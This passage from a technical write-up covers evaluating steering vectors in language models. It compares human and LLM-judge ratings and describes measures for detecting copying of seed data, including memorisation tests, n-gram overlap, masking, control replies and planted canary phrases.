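| Condition | Human raters, 30 topics | LLM judge, 300 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 3.80 | 4.07 |
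| Steered | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Literal | 1.32 | 2.73 |

Human and judge scores are roughly the same for replies that contain analogies but differ sharply for those that don't. The judge's average of 2.73 for literal replies would mean that the typical one comes close to having a shallow analogy. The literal replies that Xu prints are textbook explanations with hardly any comparisons, so the human figure looks more plausible.

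The two columns come from different samples, so the difference of 1.41 isn't an exact measure of the judge's error, but chance in the choice of topics is unlikely to explain it. Xu gives a standard error of at most 0.06 for averages over 300 replies, which implies that an average over 30 randomly chosen replies would typically be off by about 0.2. The judge's averages on the same 90 replies would allow a direct comparison. The ratings may be high because the judge rates analogy, fluency and relevance in a single answer, and a good explanation could raise all three.

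If the judge does overrate literal replies, it makes steering look weaker than it is, which shows that an LLM judge's errors don't always favor the method under test. Steering adds 1.84 points according to the human raters and only 0.61 according to the judge.

Xu compared the average human rating of each of the 90 replies with the judge's analogy rating. The rank correlation was 0.663 (95% confidence interval 0.534 to 0.763). By model, it was 0.807 for Qwen, 0.604 for Gemma and 0.502 for Llama, which steering affected least. The human ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy rating as with its fluency or relevance ratings, so the analogy rating is at least measuring something specific to analogies.

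The judge may be detecting whether a reply contains an analogy rather than measuring how good the analogy is. A third of the replies were literal, and humans rated those far below the rest. A simpler judge could give all the literal replies one low mark and all the replies with an analogy one high mark. If the human raters ranked all 30 literal replies at the bottom, that judge would reach a rank correlation of √(2/3), or 0.82, which is higher than the real judge's. A program that searched for "imagine" and "think of it as" might therefore do about as well as the real judge. Xu acknowledges that the judge may reward such surface markers over the depth of the reasoning. The correlation within the steered replies alone would be a better test, because the judge would then have to tell good analogies from poor ones.

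The human ratings are convincing evidence that steering produced analogies. The risk of recitation was also small here, because the seed data were requests for explanations, not analogies the model could have repeated. In other studies, human raters would face the same difficulty as the judge, because they don't see the seed data. The crowd workers who compared texts for FUDGE apparently gave credit for mere repetition.

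### Finding verbatim and near-verbatim copies

Researchers have defined copying precisely to study whether language models memorise their training data. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) uses a standard definition. A training text of n tokens is (n, k)-memorised if the model, given the first k tokens and always picking the most probable next token, produces the remaining n − k exactly.

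This method can also be used as a stress test for steering. The evaluator gives the steered model the opening "The bride walked down" and checks whether it completes the seed sentence, then repeats the test without steering. If the model completes 30 of 100 seed texts with the vector and 2 without it, the vector has stored a good deal of text. Copying is easier in this test than in normal use, because a user who asks about drains won't supply the first four words of a seed sentence.

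For ordinary replies, a simpler check is to find the longest run of consecutive words that a reply shares with any seed text. Unlike ROUGE-L, this check doesn't allow gaps, so scattered function words hardly count.

Exact matching misses a copied passage with a few changes, and so does the definition of Zhang, Shang and Li. To catch near-verbatim copies, an evaluator can count the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a passage into the seed text, and set a tolerance, for example 20% of the seed text's length. The invented reply that begins "A bride walked slowly down the aisle" counts as a copy because it needs three such edits to become the 17-word seed sentence, which is 18% of that sentence's length.

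N-gram novelty is the reverse of n-gram precision: the share of the reply's n-word sequences that occur nowhere in the seed data.

The table shows these measures for the five invented replies about a weekend, with n = 3 and the wedding sentence as the only seed data.

| Reply | Longest shared run (words) | Three-word novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | 17 | 0.12 |
| Near-verbatim passage | 7 | 0.44 |
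| Repeated keywords | 2 | 1 |
| Repeated template | 1 | 1 |
| New words | 1 | 1 |

Both measures find copied passages but miss repeated templates and repeated keywords. To find a repeated template, the evaluator can replace every word with its part of speech and search again. The template reply ("in matching trainers while their friends cheered from the pavement") then shares a run of nine parts of speech with the seed sentence. Such patterns are common in English, so a match is weak evidence of copying without a comparison. Repeated keywords require masking, which is described below.

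The length at which a run of matching words becomes suspicious also depends on the topic. "Walked down the aisle" could come from any text about a wedding, while "father wept in the front", only one word longer, almost certainly comes from the seed sentence. Zhang, Shang and Li look for verbatim runs of 20 tokens in part of their analysis. That threshold is far too strict for steered replies, which are sometimes only 60 tokens long.

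**Comparing with a model that hasn't seen the text.** Memorisation research has a more sensitive test. For each token of a training text, Zhang, Shang and Li compute

ωₜ = log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − log p_ref(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

where p comes from the model under suspicion and p_ref from a reference model that knows the subject but has had less exposure to the text. Take the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models find "is" very likely after "phone number", so ω is close to zero there. Only a model that has seen the sentence finds the digits likely, so ω is large for them.

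The test used texts that some models had seen in training and others had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ω scored 0.95 at finding the tokens that a model predicted better because it had seen the text, while the model's own confidence scored 0.48. The probability a model gives a sentence therefore doesn't show whether the model has memorised it, unless that probability is compared with that of a model that hasn't memorised it.

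The equivalent for steering would be to train two vectors, one on all the wedding texts and one on the same texts without the sentence about the bride. Both should make "bride" and "aisle" more likely. If only the first makes "front row" more likely, it has encoded a detail of that sentence. Zhang, Shang and Li studied models whose weights had been trained on the texts, so we don't yet know how well this works for vectors. They also warn that a high value at a single token can reflect legitimate learning, which is a reason to look at whole passages.

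### Masking the seed words

Masking tests whether a reply still expresses the concept once the seed vocabulary is gone. The evaluator replaces every content word that occurs in the seed data with a blank and has the judge rate the concept again. The stuffed reply about the drain becomes:

*Pour boiling water down the drain, then use a plunger, as steadily as a ___ ___ down the ___ in ___ ___. If the clog gives way, even her ___ will ___ in the ___ ___.*

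Few judges would find a wedding in the text that remains. The fresh reply loses no words, so it keeps its rating. The software has to recognise different forms of a word, since the seed sentence has "walked" and "wept" where the other reply has "walks" and "weep". Only the concept rating is meaningful, because the blanks ruin the fluency of any text.

Masking is harder to interpret with a realistic amount of seed data. Among 72 wedding texts, several will mention vows and guests, so masking removes those words from the fresh reply too. The evaluator can reduce this problem by masking only words that are much more frequent in the positive examples than in the negative ones, but these will still include "bride" and "groom". The rating is therefore expected to fall even without copying, and a fall suggests copying only if it is larger than the fall for replies that can't have been copied.

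The blanks themselves may also affect the ratings if the judge guesses the missing words or fails to interpret the text. To estimate this effect, the evaluator can mask the same number of randomly chosen content words and compare the ratings.

### Control replies and a worked example

Every measure of overlap has the problem that masking has. On-topic texts share words anyway, so an overlap of 30% means nothing by itself. Three kinds of control reply, all to the same instructions, account for different sources of shared wording:

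- Unsteered replies show how much overlap comes from ordinary English and from the instructions.
- Replies steered towards another concept show how much comes from steering as such. If one language model wrote all the seed texts, for example, any vector built from them may bring in its favourite phrases.
- Replies from a model that was prompted for the same concept, without seeing the seed texts, show how much comes from the topic.

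The third control is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. If the prompt contains the same concept description as the seed data, the model can copy from that description, so the evaluator should count overlap with it separately. The prompted replies should also express the concept about as strongly as the steered ones, because a reply entirely about a wedding will share more wedding words with the seed data than one that mentions a wedding in passing.

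The following proposed check combines these controls with the judge and masking. It is not an established test, and all the numbers are invented. An evaluator uses different methods to build two wedding vectors, A and B, from the same 72 texts, and collects 100 replies for each row.

| Replies | Share a run of six or more words with the seed data | Content words also in the seed data | Concept score | Concept score after masking |
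|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1% | 12% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steered towards funerals | 2% | 17% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompted for weddings | 3% | 31% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Vector A | 4% | 33% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Vector B | 22% | 46% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The two vectors have equally good concept scores. Comparing them only with the unsteered model would be misleading because both would seem to copy. Even vector A's replies share almost three times as many content words with the seed data as the unsteered model's do. But prompted replies share 31% of their content words with texts the model never saw, so vector A's 33% is about what the topic produces by itself. The masking results support this, since vector A and prompting both keep two thirds of their concept score.

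Vector B differs on every measure. Its replies share long runs of text with the seed data 19 percentage points more often than the prompted replies do, with a margin of error of about 9 points at 100 replies per row. After masking, it keeps only a quarter of its concept score. An evaluator would conclude that most of vector B's score depends on wording from the seed data.

Vector B's replies could still overlap more with the wedding texts without any copying, because the vector may produce more conventional wedding prose than the prompted model, and such prose shares more phrases with any collection of wedding texts. To test this, the evaluator can build a vector from each half of the 72 texts and check, as with SteerScope's five example sets, whether each vector's replies overlap more with the half it was built from than with the other half.

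A planted phrase makes the comparison even clearer. The evaluator adds an odd but harmless detail, such as a goose in a bow tie, to a few texts in one half of the seed data. Prompted replies about weddings will almost never mention it. If the goose appears in replies from that half's vector but not in replies from the other half's, it can only have come from the seed data. A single planted phrase may be easier or harder to store than ordinary text, so it is better to plant several and vary how often each occurs.
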